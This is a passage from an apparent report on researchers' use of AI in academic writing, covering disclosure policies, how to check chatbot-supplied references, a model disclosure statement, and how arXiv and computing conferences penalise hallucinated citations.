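A second disagreement is about facts. Supporters of compulsory disclosure expect it to become routine, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that vague and demanding rules lead authors to hide their use of AI. An experiment could test part of this by comparing reviewers' scores for the same manuscript with and without a disclosure. If the scores were alike, the main argument for voluntary disclosure of language help would weaken. If reviewers scored the disclosed version lower, journals that demand disclosure would first have to change how they treat it, or hide it from reviewers.

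The editors who forbid AI in opinion pieces also disagree with other editors about whether a text's origin matters if the text is accurate and its author takes responsibility for it. Experiments will not settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether people read opinion pieces for the argument or for the person who wrote them.

Publishers are trying to agree on a common form of AI disclosure. STM's *AI disclosure in research* names COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy as partners in a global reporting standard. In July 2026, the International Science Council (2026) listed the open questions: which uses authors should disclose, where in the article, in what structure, whether they may leave the statement empty, and how to signal responsibility. It also wants a standard that researchers with little institutional support can follow as easily as others.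 That favours a short form that every author completes over long prompt logs.

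## Checking references, disclosing use and enforcing the rules

An author who follows the strictest rule on each point can submit to almost any journal, and two sets of guidance help turn the rules into a routine. *Artificial intelligence-assisted academic writing* (Cheng, Calhoun and Reedy, 2025) is for researchers who study medical simulation. An international panel published a checklist in March 2026 after comparing the AI rules of 15 publishers. According to MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations*, the panel used the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their answers over several rounds until they largely agree. Both sets are based on expert judgement rather than trials of whether authors who follow the advice make fewer mistakes. Together with the journals' own rules, they suggest six steps: decide on the task, protect confidential data, keep a record, check every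 reference, rewrite and disclose.

### Working with a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues suggest two questions for deciding which tasks to give a language model: whether the task suits what the model is trained to do, and whether delegating it would weaken the author's own thinking. They find correcting grammar, improving readability and translating the most acceptable uses, because the ideas are already in the text. They consider outlining, summarising and brainstorming acceptable if the author evaluates the answer critically. An outline based on the author's own notes is safer than one based only on a topic, because with only a topic ChatGPT has to supply the content as well as the order. Cheng and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to list its own ethical uses and found many of the items oversimplified.

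Authors should remove confidential material, such as patients' details and colleagues' unpublished work, before pasting text into a chatbot. Deleting names may not be enough in a case report, where a rare disease, an age and a hospital can identify the patient. It also matters whether the service stores what users enter. The organisers of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference made sure the company running their AI detector would keep no data from submissions. Authors can ask whether their university's chatbot licence gives the same protection.

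A record of each session should include the tool, its version, the date, the request, and copies of the draft and reference list from before the session. The copies are needed in case the tool corrupts the references, as happened with a 2024 article on wildlife disease policy. According to *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, the lead author had used ChatGPT to format and update the references without telling the co-authors. ChatGPT replaced accurate entries with false ones, including one dated 2026. The authors could supply a correct list because the original references came from the lead author's master's thesis.

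Cheng and colleagues warn authors against using a chatbot's text word for word, and advise having a native speaker of the target language review any translation. The panel's checklist gives rules for each section of a paper. In the methods, AI may improve readability but not fill in missing steps. If a chatbot changes "We froze the samples" to "We froze the samples at −80 °C", it has invented a fact that the author might overlook because it is probably right. In the results, AI may polish the sentences, but the numbers must come from the experiment, so the author should check each one against the original after every edit.

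### One reference through the check

Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) printed a reference that ChatGPT gave to support its false claim about homocysteine, vitamin K and bone. This reference illustrates the check well because it looks sound and has an identifier.

| Step | What the author does | Result for this reference |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the identifier | Enter PMID 12352394 in PubMed | A 2002 paper on titanium staples in urological surgery |
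| Search the exact title | Look for "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" in PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar | No such paper by Kallajoki exists |
| Compare authors and journal | Set the printed details beside the record | Kallajoki in *Osteoporosis International* against Grubb in the *Journal of Urology*; only the date agrees |
| Open the paper | Read at least the relevant part | There is nothing to open |
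| Find the supporting sentence | Copy it into the notes beside the reference | No sentence, and the claim itself is false |

A wrong PMID alone does not prove fabrication, because an author can mistype a digit. Searching for the title distinguishes a typing error from an invented work. Google Scholar lists some works that do not exist, so the author needs a page from the publisher, a library or a database such as PubMed to confirm that a work exists.

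Comparing author names catches many of the remaining errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, found 17 hallucinated references, all of which included invented author names. The comparison can also lead to a real source. One reference in a machine-learning textbook that Springer Nature retracted in 2025 named a researcher who had never published in the cited journal but had a related unpublished preprint. A writer who finds such a preprint can read it and, if it supports the claim, cite it correctly.

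The last step matters most here, because an author who deletes only the false reference might replace it with a real paper on homocysteine and bone. Such a paper could support ChatGPT's two correct statements about how homocysteine damages bone, but not the one about vitamin K. The new reference would then be an unsupported citation and harder to detect than the old one. The author has to delete the statement about vitamin K as well as the false reference.

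*258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), from Paperpal, which sells a reference checker, adds two checks: whether a journal has retracted the work, and whether the citations in the text match the reference list. It also gives a common example of an unsupported citation, in which the source reports a correlation but the author writes that one thing causes the other.

If the first three steps take two minutes per reference, checking a list of 40 takes 80 minutes. Reading the papers takes far longer, but the author should have done that anyway. Dedicated academic search tools can shorten the early steps. Tay checked 100 references from such tools and concluded that they almost never invent a paper, because they retrieve real records and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Some references still had small errors copied from the index, and some cited real papers that didn't support the claim.

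### A model disclosure

According to RheumNow's summary, the JAMA Network requires authors to state the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates they used it, how and where they used it, and that they take responsibility. The invented example below includes all six elements.

> We used ChatGPT (GPT-5.5, OpenAI) from 3 to 14 September 2026 to reword the introduction and discussion for clarity and to shorten the abstract. We compared every change with our own draft and rejected those that altered the meaning. We did not use it to find or format references, analyse data or draft new text, and we entered no patient data. We take full responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the content.

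The second and third sentences go beyond the six elements. Cheng and colleagues recommend stating how the authors handled the output, such as whether they reviewed or edited it, and this helps a reader more than the version number does. In the third sentence, the authors deny the uses that worry editors most. That denial is false if any of them asked the chatbot for even one reference, so they also have a reason to check their record.

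Journals want the AI disclosure statement in different places. JAMA puts it in the acknowledgements, whereas Cheng and colleagues prefer the methods section because readers may never reach the end of a paper. The Canadian medical journal BCMJ, in its policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, asks for it in both the cover letter and the acknowledgements. JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, first issued its policy in 2023. Since October 2026 it has asked a separate question about AI at submission and published the answer. Authors can write one paragraph and copy it wherever the journal asks for it.

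### arXiv's one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced on 14 May 2026 that authors who submitted unchecked AI output would face a one-year ban. Authors may still use AI to write. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the model's output. Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers.

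According to The Next Web, a moderator finds the evidence, the section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv also uses a detection algorithm and accepts readers' complaints about papers already online.

The conditions for returning are milder than the announcement suggested. Dietterich said that after the year-long suspension, arXiv would post an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that this requirement applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three accepted papers.

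Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because science has many rules and few means of enforcing them. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it, citing the audit of 111 million references, which estimated that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references would appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal, but if they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little to fear. For example, if arXiv caught one offending paper in ten, the average ban per offending paper would be about five weeks. Many offenders also do not know that their list contains a false reference, so the threat of a ban can affect them only when they decide whether to check it.

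The other main objection is that the rule can punish co-authors for what one author did. ScienceAlert points out that many papers have four or five authors and some have hundreds, each trusting the others to do their part. Under the rule as announced, the wildlife paper's co-authors could all have been banned, even though they did not know that the lead author had used ChatGPT.

arXiv has answered this for the extremes. Sigurðsson said that if one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a faulty paper, arXiv will leave the main sanction to the collaboration. People whose names someone added without their consent are not responsible, and arXiv would generally refer whoever added them to their institution. That leaves the ordinary team of five. Joint responsibility is fairer for references than for most parts of a paper, because a statistician and a surgeon are equally able to look up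 a title. But it is fair only if everyone sees the final version, so the submitting author should send the finished file, including the reference list, to the whole team.

### Conferences that reject papers

Computer science conferences have gone further than most journals, partly because they review thousands of papers at once and organisers can screen them together.

| Conference | What leads to a penalty | Penalty |
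|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | A reference to a non-existent work, or one with egregiously wrong details | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A reference to a non-existent work | Rejection of papers already accepted |
| EMNLP 2026 | One non-existent title, or three references with at least half the authors wrong | Rejection |
| EACL 2027 | Any reference that nobody can verify | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all authors from two conferences |

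ICLR (2026) describes its procedure in the most detail. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so senior reviewers checked the flagged references and conference chairs then checked them all again. At least three people examined each affected paper. The organisers rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review, for all reasons combined, so at most 4% were rejected over false references.

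ACL, the leading conference on language processing, ran its automatic check much later, after papers had been accepted. Reviewers had already spotted many false references, but the check still found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent works. The chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have booked travel. The association's executive later decided that the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process. If the chairs had run the check before review, they would have saved the reviewers' work on those papers and could have given authors time to correct honest mistakes.

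ACL's chairs did not need to find out whether a person or a model had invented a reference, because their rule forbids both. arXiv's rule is harder to apply because it punishes unchecked AI output, and a false reference may have come from elsewhere. Sakai and colleagues, who audited language-processing conferences in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), caution that false references can come from errors in secondary sources. They also want conferences to define the offence, since some citation errors are worse than others.

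EMNLP's two criteria are the clearest attempt at a definition. According to Paperpal, the organisers rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors in August 2026. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* had warned that every author listed on such a submission might become ineligible. The organisers barred authors from resubmitting the rejected papers to that conference, but recommended further limits for 2027 only for the 35 authors (about 3%) who had several papers rejected. This is a fairer basis for punishing people, because repeated offences are better evidence of a careless habit than a single one.

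EACL will have the company GPTZero screen every bibliography for its 2027 conference, and senior organisers will verify each flag. Any unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, which is a stricter rule than EMNLP's. The rule could affect authors who cite an internal report or an obscure foreign book, unless the organisers accept other proof that the work exists.

An author accused of fabricating a reference can answer by producing the cited work, but an accusation based on an AI detector is much harder to answer. NeurIPS used the detector Pangram on submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence of substantial human contribution to another 123 (12.7%). Dated drafts and a log of AI use are the obvious evidence to offer, which is another reason to keep them.

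### Screening by journals

Journals can use the same software as conferences, but their own data can cause false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* found that the most common problem was a mismatch between the printed reference and the version in the files of the publisher, ACM. A program that reads those files may attribute a production error to the author.

*Confabulated references in the age of AI* describes a proposal to require a DOI or database number for every reference, so that a program can flag missing or invalid numbers. The rule would be easy to apply, but many books, older papers and articles from poorer countries have neither. All five references that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane would also have passed, because their PMIDs were valid. The program also has to check that the printed title and authors match the record for that number.

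Topaz and colleagues proposed that journals check references before peer review and screen papers they have already published. The early check is easier to justify because the author can still explain or correct a flagged reference. Screening old papers requires staff to investigate each flag and contact authors who may have moved, but it is the only way to remove false references already in print.

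Journals can also tell researchers when a paper falsely cites them. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson in March 2026 about a hallucinated citation involving Richardson's work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Sending such a message takes little effort, and the researcher can then watch for the same false title elsewhere.

Rejecting a paper does not necessarily keep its false references out of print. In 2023, a professor reviewing a manuscript on community radio found that it cited a 2017 article the professor had never written. The journal rejected the manuscript, but another published it months later with few changes. The professor found out only through an automatic alert, and the second journal withdrew the article. Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI peer review, similarly said that papers arXiv turns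 away become somebody else's problem, according to an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) that draws on a report in *Nature*. Journals could catch more of these papers by sharing the results of their checks, but authors would then need a way to clear a mistaken flag.

### Whether the measures change what authors do

Screening keeps the false references it catches out of one journal or conference, whatever the authors intended. It is much less clear whether any of these measures makes authors check their references more carefully. He and Bu found that AI writing grew as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. The conferences' published counts of rejected papers show that they enforced their rules, but not whether this deterred anyone. EMNLP rejected 258 papers after an explicit warning, but nobody knows how many it would have rejected without one.

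The evidence from arXiv is also inconclusive. Authors posted about 30,000 papers a month from March to July 2026 and 40,000 in September, according to 澎湃新闻. Nearly 300 volunteers were then handling about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 papers were waiting. On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but co-authors can avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000.

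Submissions kept growing after the ban, but stopping that growth was not its only purpose. A better test would be to compare the share of new papers with false references before and after May 2026. Even if that share fell, the ban might not be the cause, because some newer models rarely invent references. So far, the ban's effect on who is blamed is clearer than its effect on what authors do.

Changes to submission forms are easier to evaluate. BMJ's compulsory question produced far more disclosures than researchers find in published papers, although the two samples differ. JMIR's editors could compare disclosure rates from before and after October 2026. That would show whether a direct question makes authors more likely to disclose AI use, but not whether they check its output.

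Sakai and colleagues want authors to have the same automatic checker as the organisers, built into the software that already checks the format of conference papers. A conference could test this by giving a random half of its authors a report on their references a week before the deadline, then counting the false references in both groups' submissions. If the authors who received reports submitted far fewer false references, many of the other authors had probably not noticed their errors, and a warning would prevent more errors than a ban. If both groups submitted about as many, there would be a stronger case for penalties.
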